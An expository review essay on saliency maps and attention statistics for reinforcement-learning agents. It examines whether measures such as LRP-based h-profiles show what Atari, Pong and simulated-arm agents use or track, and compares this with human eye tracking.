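# Whether saliency-based attention statistics reveal what a trained agent is tracking

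## What does it mean to say that an agent attends to something?

A saliency map gives every part of a neural network's input a score, meant to show how much that part influenced the network's output. Researchers first made these maps for networks that classify photographs, and later applied them to agents, which are systems trained to choose actions in an environment. When the area around the ball in a video game has high scores, people tend to say that the agent is paying attention to the ball. An attention statistic expresses this as a number by adding up the scores over each object, frame after frame, to give how much of the agent's attention is on the ball, for example, and how much is on the score display.

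*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers on game-playing and similar agents and found 46 claims, spread over 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on the salient region, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three had any additional evidence, and for one of those it was more saliency maps. Whether such interpretations are justified depends on what "attention" means, and the word covers several claims of very different strength.

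### An agent that plays Pong

The Atari game Pong is simple enough to make the differences visible. Two paddles move up and down at opposite edges of the screen and hit a ball between them. The agent controls one paddle and a fixed program controls the other. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the agent gets +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent misses it, and the first side to reach 21 wins. The agent has six actions: stay, up or down, each with or without the button that starts play.

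Those +1s and −1s are the reward. The agent's policy is its learned mapping from observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible, usually with later reward counting for less.

Many agents also compute a value estimate, a single number for how much future reward to expect if the agent keeps following its current policy. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied such agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Each game frame, shrunk to a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels, passes through several image-processing layers and then a memory component that carries information from one frame to the next. The network then outputs a probability for every action and one value estimate. These two outputs can depend on different parts of the screen. For example, once a shot is certain to get past the paddle, the value estimate should drop, though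 no action is better than another. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient for the policy generally differed a lot from those most salient for the value. "The agent's attention" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which output the saliency map explains.

### Three ways to compute a saliency map

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available saliency methods into three families: gradients, perturbations and layer-wise relevance propagation. Its "h-profile", which gives the average saliency per object, is the most developed attention statistic for agents so far.

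The gradient method comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If S is the output of interest (the score for "cat", or for "move up") and xₚ is the brightness of pixel p, the saliency of that pixel is

M(p) = |∂S / ∂xₚ|

A gradient saliency map shows how much the output would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which implies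 much more than that the output is sensitive to that pixel.

Perturbation methods change the input and measure what happens. Greydanus and colleagues make a blurred copy A of the current frame I and blend it into the original through a soft round mask M centred on the point (i, j), so that only a small patch loses its detail. They run the network on both versions and compare the raw action scores π, the numbers that the network afterwards converts into probabilities:

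I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

saliency(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives a map. Blurring the ball makes its position uncertain, and the map records how much that uncertainty changes the action scores. The method uses a blur because a grey square, the obvious alternative, would add edges and colour of its own. Greydanus and colleagues note that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant. Squaring the difference removes its sign, so the map cannot show whether the ball favoured moving the paddle up or down.

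Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, splits the output score into shares, one for each pixel. It begins at the output, whose "relevance" is simply the score, and works backward. Each neuron k hands its relevance Rₖ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one put in:

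Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activity of the lower neuron and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, and the total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues point out that more than one redistribution rule meets these requirements. Beylier and colleagues use one rule for their video games and another for a simulated arm whose inputs can be negative.

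Attention weights are something else again, despite the name. Some networks, transformers among them, contain a component that computes a score eᵢ for each input position and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one,

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

and then passes on the weighted average. The weights belong to the network's own computation, whereas a saliency map is an analysis that somebody carries out on that computation. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain why the two can diverge. A weight describes one point along the way, where the representation at each position may already contain information from other positions, so a heavy weight on the ball's position could be carrying news about a paddle. Saliency methods usually cover the whole path from input to output. In text classifiers, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is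 not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting words; the weights often failed to correlate with gradient importance. The Pong agents of Greydanus and colleagues have no attention weights at all. Any talk of their attention is talk about saliency.

### A policy small enough to check by hand

Even without attention weights in the picture, "how much the ball matters" has more than one answer. Take a policy with two inputs and no hidden layers:

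output = 3 × ball height + 0.1 × score

Ball height runs from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 1 at the top, and the score is the agent's points so far. A higher output makes "up" more likely. If the ball height is 0.2 and the score is 20, the output is 2.6.

| | Ball height | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Value in this frame | 0.2 | 20 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0.1 |
| Share of total gradient | 97% | 3% |
| Contribution (weight × value) | 0.6 | 2.0 |
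| Share of total contribution | 23% | 77% |

Measured by gradient, the policy depends almost entirely on the ball, but measured by contribution it depends mostly on the score. LRP matches the contributions here, since its rule divides 2.6 into 0.6 for the ball and 2.0 for the score. A perturbation that sets each input to zero in turn also matches them.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with two investments, one returning $1.05 per dollar and the other $10. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, although the next dollar would earn more in the second. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient, here the return per dollar, a "local" attribution and the contribution to the final capital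 a "global" one. (*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses these two terms the other way round.) The distinction also applies to real networks. For networks built from the common units that pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, Ancona and colleagues prove that a standard form of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input.

Both columns of the table are correct. The gradient measures how a small change in an input would change the output, and the contribution measures how much each input added to this particular output, relative to inputs of zero. The contribution is misleading in this case for someone who wants to know what steers the paddle. During a rally the score stays the same and adds a constant 2.0, so every change in the paddle's direction comes from the ball, which can travel the full height of the screen and change the output by 3.

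The result also depends on the choice of zero as the comparison. If we instead compare with a typical late-game frame, with the ball at 0.5 and the score at 19, the ball contributes −0.9 and the score +0.1, so the ball again has the larger effect. Blurring is also a choice of comparison. Gradients have a different weakness because they depend on the units of each input. If ball height were measured in pixels on a screen 200 pixels high, its weight would be 0.015, below the score's 0.1, even though the policy would behave identically. This hardly matters among the pixels of one image, but it could matter for an agent whose inputs mix camera images with joint angles and speeds.

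### Four things "attention" might mean

Suppose the method is settled and the ball comes out bright. Four claims might follow, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest sense is *dependence*, which means that the output changes when the input changes. For example, blurring the ball shifts the action scores. A perturbation map measures dependence directly for the perturbation it uses, and a gradient measures it for very small changes. The change in output may not affect the game. The strong Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues often wins points with a shot that the opponent cannot return. After such a shot, the saliency centres entirely on the ball, even though neither paddle can affect the result. A statistic that averages over frames includes these moments along with those in which the ball could guide a decision.

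*Use* means that the policy acts on the object, as when the paddle moves up because the ball is high. Beylier and colleagues accept that attention profiles alone cannot establish this. Establishing it requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change something, preferably the game itself, and observe the agent's behaviour. Atrey and colleagues note that saliency methods alter pixels in ways the game never would, so the network may be responding to an image unlike anything in its training. Moving the ball within the game's own state avoids that problem.

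In Pong, an agent can depend on an object without using it in the expected way. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents whose saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. But the opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, and the heights of the two correlate at 99.6%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play, the agents fell to the level of random play. The game was still playable, since other agents, which worked from a list of objects that left out the opponent, could play both versions. This suggests that the first agents had been positioning their paddle by the opponent's paddle and could not play using the ball alone. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the same suspicion about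 agents trained against an opponent that always follows the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, conclude that altering the environment is the only way to expose such a shortcut explicitly. That is probably too strong, because experiments on the network's internal state might also expose it, but a saliency map that highlights all three objects does not.

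*Tracking* an object means keeping an updated internal estimate of it. A policy that moves the paddle up whenever the ball is above it in the current frame uses the ball without tracking it. An agent that tracks the ball could lose sight of it for a few frames and still move the paddle to where the ball will arrive. One test for tracking is therefore to hide the object and see whether the agent still behaves appropriately. Another is to find the estimate inside the network, change it, and see whether the actions change to match. This second test rules out an estimate that exists but doesn't affect the policy.

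Saliency maps are poorly suited to showing what an agent tracks, because the blur method alters only the current frame and leaves intact whatever the memory has kept from earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues tested memory separately by shrinking the memory component's contents by 1% at each moment. The policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, since the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The result also does not show what the memory contains.

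The strongest claim is that the agent has a *goal* involving the object, meaning that it acts to bring about some outcome, such as getting the ball past the opponent. The reward doesn't establish what that goal is, because it only specifies what the designers chose to score. Delfosse and colleagues describe how an agent can learn a "side-goal" that coincides with the intended one throughout training and diverges from it afterwards. In their example, the platform game CoinRun, the coin always sat at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved it, agents ran to the end and missed the coin. Evidence about goals has to come from situations where achieving one candidate outcome doesn't also achieve the other. For Pong, this might mean a version in which keeping the ball in play and getting it past the opponent require different shots.

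### The comparison with human gaze

Psychologists who study gaze also have to infer attention from an indirect measurement. An eye tracker records *fixations*, the short pauses, typically a few tenths of a second, in which the eyes rest on one spot. *Overt attention* is directed where the eyes point. *Covert attention* shifts elsewhere without an eye movement, as when a Pong player looks at the ball while monitoring the opponent's paddle in peripheral vision. Gaze researchers draw regions around objects, add up the fixations inside each, and then have to argue for what the totals show about the viewer's mind. Researchers who interpret a table of saliency per object make much the same inference. Beylier and colleagues cite 2021 work by Guo and colleagues in which agents' saliency in Atari games became more similar to human gaze over training.

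Unlike human gaze, a saliency map does not determine what information comes in. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so a person looking at the ball sees it in detail and sees less detail elsewhere. A person who never looked at the opponent's paddle has at best a blurred impression of it. A Pong agent of the kind described here receives the entire frame every time, and nothing it does corresponds to a glance. A researcher later computes the saliency map, choosing a method and an output to explain, and another researcher could compute a different map from the same frame and network. A dark patch over the opponent's paddle therefore does not settle whether the agent is tracking it, because the network received every pixel of the paddle.

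## How are saliency maps turned into attention statistics, and what have they found?

A saliency map covers a single moment, but an agent plays through thousands of moments in one game. To turn maps into an attention statistic, researchers have to choose which frames to analyse, mark out the objects in them and combine the scores of the pixels inside each object. The rule for combining scores can determine which object ranks highest.

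Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, built the forerunner of today's attention statistics using the Atari game Breakout. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks at the top, and scores for every brick the ball removes. Strong players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets above the bricks and removes them from there without returning to the paddle.

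To find out when in training an agent picks up this strategy, they trained six networks and saved each one at 200 points along the way. Every saved copy then received the same frames, taken from a game that a fully trained network had played. (An early copy would never dig a tunnel, so in its own games there would be no tunnel to measure.) They computed relevance with LRP and scored each object by

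r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object with r = 1 gets as much relevance per pixel as the frame does on average. The ball's score rose first, then the paddle's. The tunnel's score began to rise after 40 or 50 rounds of training, each of 100,000 updates, and levelled off at about round 80.

The tunnel result depends on the LRP rule used for the first layer. A tunnel is a gap in the bricks made of black pixels, which the network receives as zeros. Under the LRP rule described earlier, an input of zero contributes nothing and gets no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used another rule for the first layer, which ignores pixel values and divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their squared weights. Black regions can then receive relevance, but it also spreads over the whole 8 by 8 pixel patch that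 a first-layer neuron covers, even if the ball fills only a corner of it. When they repeated the analysis with gradients, the tunnel got no saliency from any of the six networks, so a statistic based on gradient maps alone would have shown no sign of the strategy.

### The h-profile step by step

In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) applied the idea to a game they designed. The h-profile ("h" for "hierarchical", because it ranks objects) took its present form in November 2025, and Beylier and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

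The procedure starts from 50 labelled inputs. In the video games, an input is a stack of four consecutive greyscale frames, which lets the network detect motion, and the labels assign pixels to objects. For Atari games, the labels of moving objects come from coordinates in the game's memory. Beylier and colleagues collected the inputs from 10 untrained and 10 trained agents, and accepted an input only if every object was on the screen and no two objects overlapped. This keeps one object's saliency from being counted in another's sum, but it also excludes frames in which the ball overlaps a paddle, which are close to the moments when the agent's choice matters most.

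They then used the same 50 inputs for all agents and all stages of training. As a check, they repeated the Breakout analysis with new inputs collected at each measurement. The curves kept their overall shape, but for two of the four training algorithms the shares of the ball and the bricks differed noticeably at some points.

LRP runs in two passes. The video-game networks have a last hidden layer of 512 neurons just before the output. The first pass divides the output score among these neurons and gives neuron k a relevance Rₖ. Beylier and colleagues keep only the smallest set S of neurons that together hold at least 90% of the relevance, which saves computation and removes some noise. The second pass starts from each of these neurons in turn, with its relevance set to 1 and all others set to 0, and goes back to the pixels. The result is one map per neuron. For each object o, they add up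 the relevance of its pixels on each map, multiply by Rₖ, add over the neurons and average over the inputs:

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ∈S Rₖ(x) · Σₚ∈o Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

Here x runs over the N = 50 inputs and p over the pixels of the object.

Suppose that for one input, three neurons have relevance 6, 3 and 0.5. The first two hold 9 of the 9.5, or 95%, so the third drops out. The first neuron's map puts 0.5 on the ball and 0.1 on the bricks, and the second's puts 0.1 on the ball and 0.7 on the bricks. The ball's total is then 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3, and the bricks' total is 6 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.7. Beylier and colleagues plot these totals as proportions and normally leave out the background. A brick share of 60% therefore means 60% of the relevance on the listed objects, however much falls elsewhere on the screen.

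The choices of 50 inputs and a 90% threshold seem to matter little. Beylier and colleagues recomputed profiles with between 5 and 200 inputs and with thresholds from 10% to 100%, and the number of inputs changed the values of h but not the overall pattern. The choice of propagation rule matters more. For the video games they use a rule that passes relevance only along positive contributions, and maps made with this rule provably come to depend very little on a deep network's later layers.

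The choice of layer also affects what the profile measures. Under A2C and PPO, two of the training algorithms in the study, the last hidden layer feeds both the action probabilities and the value estimate. The 2024 paper refers only to the "actor", the part that chooses actions, but a neuron in a shared layer may mainly help predict reward. When LRP starts from the action output, the weights Rₖ are larger for neurons that matter more for the action. The versions of the profile that Beylier and colleagues built from other saliency methods lack these weights and measure how each pixel affects the layer's activity, so for A2C and PPO they combine influences on action with influences on reward prediction.

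### Sums, means and the size of an object

The 2024 metrics used the same two passes but took a mean where the h-profile takes a sum. For each neuron's map, Beylier and colleagues divided the relevance on an object by V, the number of its pixels with non-zero relevance:

h₂₀₂₄(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ∈S Rₖ(x) · (1/V) Σₚ∈o Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

They used 150 inputs and added a second measure for combinations of objects. A neuron counted towards the combination "ball and own paddle" if both objects had a mean above 25% of that neuron's highest object mean and no other object registered. The measure for a combination was the total relevance of its neurons, averaged over the inputs. In trained agents, most of the relevance was in neurons for balls alone or for balls together with one of the paddles.

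An h-profile can't distinguish one neuron that responds to both the ball and the paddle from two neurons that respond to one object each. This matters in Pong because playing means relating the height of the ball to the height of the paddle, and a neuron that responds to both might compute the difference between the two heights.

Replacing the mean with a sum makes the size of an object count. Take a Breakout frame with 600 brick pixels and a ball of 4 pixels:

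| | Bricks | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 600 | 4 |
| Relevance per pixel (mean) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Total relevance (sum) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Share of the total | 75% | 25% |

Summing the relevance over each object's pixels gives the bricks three times as much attention as the ball, while taking the mean gives the ball fifty times as much as the bricks. The sum is the natural choice for measuring how much the wall as a whole contributed to the output, and the mean for finding where the relevance is concentrated. The bricks' 75% share of the summed relevance is little evidence of interest in bricks, because a map with the same relevance on every pixel would give them 600/604, or 99%.

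The 2024 mean leaves out pixels with zero relevance. If 6 brick pixels had a relevance of 0.05 each and the other 594 had none, the bricks' mean would be 0.05, the same as the ball's.

Object size matters much less when we compare agents on identical frames. Suppose a second agent puts 0.0002 on each brick pixel and the same 0.05 on each ball pixel. Its brick total is 0.12, against 0.60 for the first agent. The ratio is 5 whether we compare sums or means, because both totals cover the same 600 pixels. When we compare bricks with the ball within one agent's profile, the bricks cover 600 pixels and the ball covers 4, so the ratio of their sums includes a factor of 150 that has nothing to do with the agent.

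The cancellation is exact only for the raw totals. As shares, the two agents' values are 75% and 37.5%, a ratio of 2, because the bricks also contribute heavily to the total we divide by. With only two objects, converting to shares can't change the order of the agents, but with more objects it could in principle. Using raw totals instead wouldn't solve this, because under LRP they grow with the network's output score, and different algorithms produce outputs on different scales.

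Beylier and colleagues tested the effect of size by training A2C agents on versions of Pong with larger or smaller objects. When they doubled the size of the ball and left the paddles alone, the ball's share of attention was already much higher before training. An untrained agent has learned nothing about balls, so the extra attention came from the measurement. Agents also learned faster with the doubled ball, reaching their final level after about 2 million steps, compared with 3 million in the normal game. Beylier and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the ball's effect on the measurement from its effect on learning.

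This makes the earliest part of their training curves hard to interpret. In Breakout, all four algorithms begin with much of their attention on the bricks and the score display, then shift towards the ball and the paddle. The shift may reflect something the agents learned about the game, or it may be what happens when a network whose relevance was initially spread roughly in proportion to area becomes selective about anything at all.

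A few extreme pixels can also distort a sum. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports this for photographs, where researchers compare the attribution inside a box around the object with the attribution in the whole image. For one widely used network, plain gradient maps ranked first on this measure because a handful of very high scores dominated the sum. The paper instead counts how many of the n highest-scoring pixels fall inside the box, where n is the number of pixels in the box. Nobody seems to have tried this with game objects, though it would be easy to do.

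### Bricks in Breakout

The most striking result in Beylier and colleagues comes from comparing agents on identical frames, so object size is not the main worry. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. DQN and QR-DQN estimate how much reward will follow each possible action and normally take the action with the highest estimate. Both also keep a replay buffer, a store of past moments of play that they reuse many times in training. All the agents had the same network architecture up to the output layer.

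In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. Skill does not explain the gap, because QR-DQN scored around 400 points, much like A2C and PPO, while DQN stopped at around 200.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the change in reward,

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

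so that −1 means a complete collapse. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. As a control they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which covers a similar number of pixels, and no algorithm suffered. The control matters a great deal, because it shows that the DQN agents were not simply upset by any change to the picture.

The recolouring shows that the agents depended on the bricks and that this dependence affected their scores. How they used the bricks is still unknown. They might have been aiming at gaps, or estimating the remaining reward from the number of bricks left. The exact shade may also have mattered. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, trained 247 simulated users, each a model of a human arm that points at or follows a target, and varied the brightness of the scene. The agents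 that pointed best had trained with a black target on a black background, and even small changes in brightness made them fail. In general, agents coped best when the new scene kept the order of brightness from training, such as a target darker than its background. Recolouring the bricks might lower scores far more if it reversed such an order than if it kept it, so it would be better to try several shades.

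The algorithms' profiles may also differ simply because their networks have different outputs. A DQN network predicts future reward, which in Breakout depends on how many bricks remain. The action output of an A2C network does not require this information.

The replay-buffer experiment is evidence that something besides the type of output affects the attention statistics. Beylier and colleagues trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 stored moments. Attention to bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, although the type of output stayed the same. When the bricks changed colour, performance also dropped less for DQN agents with small buffers, but the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Each curve averages only three agents, and buffer size changes much about training besides attention. Still, this is the best evidence in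 the Breakout study, because Beylier and colleagues varied one setting within one algorithm and the statistic changed along with the behaviour. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found that DQN agents with a smaller buffer put less relevance on the tunnel, and that a very large buffer made the shift towards it later and more abrupt.

The differences between algorithms appear in all four games. Beylier and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of profiles and tested whether agents from the same algorithm were closer to each other than to the rest. Their statistic, R, is 0 if the groups are mixed together and 1 if they are completely separate. It was 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pacman. The p-value was 0.01 for every game, but this is less informative than it looks because 0.01 is the lowest value possible with the 99 random reshufflings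 of the labels they used. The groups are distinct, but each algorithm also used its own learning rate and other settings, so the learning rule may not be what separates them.

### A second ball in Pong

Atari games give researchers little control over the reward, so Beylier and colleagues wrote their own Pong in three versions. The first is the normal game. The distractor version adds a second ball that bounces like the first but earns no reward. In the dual version, the second ball gives +1 when the agent hits it and −1 when it gets past the agent, and it passes through the opponent's paddle.

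They trained 50 A2C agents on each version. Agents trained on the distractor version put most of their ball attention on the original ball and some on the useless one. Agents trained on the dual version favoured the second ball, but only slightly, according to the 2024 paper. The two groups' profiles separated almost perfectly (R = 0.97).

Beylier and colleagues used a two-ball choice test to connect the profiles to behaviour. Both balls arrive at the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent can hit only one. Over 100 trials with each of 20 agents per version, agents more often hit the ball with higher attention, and the distractor agents still sometimes went for the useless ball. They conclude that the profile can reveal unintended strategies that arise from the reward's design.

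The agreement between attention and choice is real, but an agent that chased both balls may have had trouble telling them apart rather than learned an "unintended strategy". One ball is light grey and the other yellow, and the software converts every frame to greyscale before the agent receives it. The standard conversion gives the light grey ball a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow ball about 226. In the distractor version, the balls also move by the same rules.

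The near-identical greys also weaken the control for colour. Beylier and colleagues trained 20 new agents per version with the colours exchanged, found the same pattern of attention, and took this as confirmation that the agents' choices did not rely on low-level cues. But exchanging the colours hardly changed the agents' input. The new agents also trained with the exchanged colours from the start, so they could have learned to recognise the balls by their new brightness. The control does rule out the possibility that the saliency method simply favours one colour. Testing how an agent identifies a ball would require changing the colours after training.

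The agents could also have used the opponent's paddle to tell the balls apart, because the program places it at the height of the original ball. Delfosse and colleagues exposed the same kind of cue in ordinary Pong by making the opponent invisible. Hiding the opponent in the choice test would show whether these agents relied on its position.

An experiment in the appendix of the 2024 paper is in some ways more persuasive. The profiles of the dual-version agents showed unusually high attention on the two displayed scores, even though the score doesn't affect where a ball goes. When Beylier and colleagues ran the choice test with all 861 combinations of displayed scores, they found that the scores influenced which ball the agents hit, in ways that differed from agent to agent. Some agents mostly went for the original ball until their own score approached 40, then switched to the second ball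 (the game ends at 41). Others chose according to whether the opponent had more or fewer than 10 points.

Here the statistic pointed to something few people would have guessed, and an intervention on the game confirmed it. But the researchers rescaled each agent's results before comparing them, which hides how large the influence was. They also did not run the test on agents from the other versions, whose attention to the scores was lower.

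Gradient and perturbation profiles of these Pong agents show more attention to the agent's displayed score than LRP profiles do. Beylier and colleagues later suggested that these two methods are less precise and let saliency spill over from the paddle to the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. That could be right, but the scores had an effect of their own in the dual version at least, which casts doubt on this explanation.

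Reward also shapes attention in driving agents. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) compared agents trained with a complete reward to agents trained with a minimal one. In several scenarios, attention correlated positively with risk under one reward and negatively under the other. They recommend attention analysis as a practical way to check that a reward function has had its intended effect. For that purpose, as with the two balls, it would help to know whether the agents also drive differently where their attention differs.

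### Buttons that move

In the third study by Beylier and colleagues, PPO agents control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles instead of playing video games. The agent receives camera images and proprioception, which is information about the body's own position and movement, such as joint angles and velocities. In one task, the agent uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Attention to proprioception rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and attention to vision rose later, once reward depended on getting the car into its parking space.

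In the other task, a display shows a colour and the agent has to press whichever of four buttons matches it. The agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that, because the buttons never moved, the agents had learned where to reach and no longer needed to look at them. So they trained a second group with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, the ten agents with moving buttons gave significantly more attention to the buttons than the ten with static ones (p = 0.009).

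The hypothesis is sensible and the difference is in the predicted direction, but the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4 for the static group. The two groups differ in competence as well as in their need to look, and either could change the profile. A more direct test would be to move the buttons on agents that had already mastered the static version. If those agents reach from memory, they should press where the buttons used to be.

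The result also depends somewhat on the saliency method. With gradients, attention to the buttons was again higher on average in the moving group, but the difference did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01. Unlike the comparison between the two groups, the comparison of proprioception with vision is made within a single profile. It compares a short list of body measurements with all the pixels of an image, so it has a similar problem to comparing the bricks with the ball.

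### Safeguards and limits

Atrey and colleagues had complained that researchers too easily read stories into saliency maps, and Beylier and colleagues designed their procedure to guard against this. One of their five safeguards is the h-profile, which replaces a few hand-picked pictures with a number for every object. They also take measurements throughout training, compare agents under controlled conditions, test the resulting claims against behaviour and repeat the main findings with other saliency methods.

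The behavioural tests provide most of the evidence. Without the recoloured bricks, the difference between 60% and 20% would be hard to interpret. Repeating the analysis with other saliency methods also helps. DQN and QR-DQN still showed heavy attention to the bricks, but the amounts varied by method. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, so an overseer who had only the SmoothGrad profile would have seen a smaller contrast between the algorithms.

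The methods differ most in how much saliency they put on the background. In the custom Pong games, gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation all put more than 60% of their saliency on pixels that belong to no object, while LRP put more on the objects. Beylier and colleagues count this in LRP's favour, as a sign that its maps are cleaner. Maps concentrated on objects suit a statistic about objects, but preferring them for this reason assumes that the agents' outputs depend mainly on the pixels inside the objects, which the statistic is partly meant to test. Some of the background saliency is due to area, since most of a Pong screen is background, but some may be informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who also preferred LRP, found that gradients in Breakout were strongest just beside the ball, and explained that the output would change most if the ball were in those places. A profile that leaves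 out the background loses this information.

Beylier and colleagues say the main limit of their approach is that someone has to define the objects in advance, and that choice can bias the result. They tested its effect on one agent in the car-parking task, using labels at four levels of detail, from whole objects such as "car" down to every geometric part in the scene. Deleting an object's label changed the coarse profiles most, while swapping labels changed the finest profiles most. They also acknowledge that object labels may obscure relations such as distances and velocities. This limitation is serious in Pong. The profile has no entry for the gap between ball and paddle, so an agent that steers by that gap will appear to attend to the ball and to the paddle.

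## What does eye tracking show about what a person is processing?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether where people look shows what they are processing, and much of what they have learned about measurement also applies to saliency maps. In both fields, researchers have to deal with attention that can't be assigned to a single object. For example, people who follow several moving dots at once spend much of the time looking at the empty space between them.

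### The eye-mind assumption

In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed a theory of reading based on two assumptions. The *eye-mind assumption* is that readers process only the word they are looking at. The *immediacy assumption* is that they do all the processing they can on that word before looking away. If both hold, the time a reader spends looking at a word equals the time they spend processing it. Just and Carpenter tracked the eyes of 14 people reading texts of about 150 words and averaged the time spent on each word across readers. Properties of the words, such as rarity and number of syllables, accounted for 72% of the variation in these averages.

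Researchers now usually use the term for a weaker claim. Matzen, Stites and Gastelum (2021), in *Studying visual search without an eye tracker*, describe it as the assumption that people fixate the information they are attending to, which they consider reasonable in most cases. They argue that few tasks lead people to look at one thing while attending to another, apart from experiments that instruct them to keep their eyes elsewhere.

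The best evidence for a link between gaze and attention comes from just before the eyes move. People shift their eyes several times a second in fast jumps called *saccades*. According to *Selective visual processing across competition episodes* (2013), numerous studies have found that covert attention reaches the target of a purposeful saccade before the eyes do. In experiments by Deubel and Schneider, people prepared a saccade to a cued position and had to identify a character that flashed before their eyes moved. They did best when the character appeared where their eyes were about to go. *The spread of presaccadic attention depends on the spatial configuration* (2019) reports that the effect is strongest in the last 150 milliseconds before the saccade.

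Attention and gaze are therefore often in different places, but only briefly and in a predictable order. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) quotes Keith Rayner, a leading researcher on reading, who defended eye tracking on this basis. Rayner argued that in tasks such as reading, attention and gaze mostly coincide, and that when they separate, it is because attention has already moved to where the eyes will go next.

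The strict version of the assumption fails even in reading. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) point out in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* that readers often skip short words, but skip three-letter verbs less often than "the". This suggests that readers pick up something about a word before deciding whether to look at it, but Just and Carpenter's method gave every skipped word a processing time of zero.

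### Attending without looking

People can also deliberately attend to a place they are not looking at. In an experiment reported in *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (Posner, Snyder and Davidson, 1980), 12 volunteers kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and pressed a key as soon as any letter appeared 7 degrees to the left or right. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.) Beforehand they saw either an arrow, which pointed to the correct side 80% of the time, or a plus sign, which meant that both sides were equally likely. The average reaction time was 249 milliseconds when the letter appeared on the side the arrow pointed to, 266 after a plus sign and 297 when it appeared on the opposite side from the arrow. Advance information about which letter would appear made no such difference, so the benefit came from knowing where to attend.

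The result depends on the volunteers keeping their eyes still. In an earlier study, Posner and other colleagues found eye movements of more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials did not affect the outcome. After that, Posner and colleagues monitored the eyes in only some of their experiments, again without finding that eye movements changed the results much.

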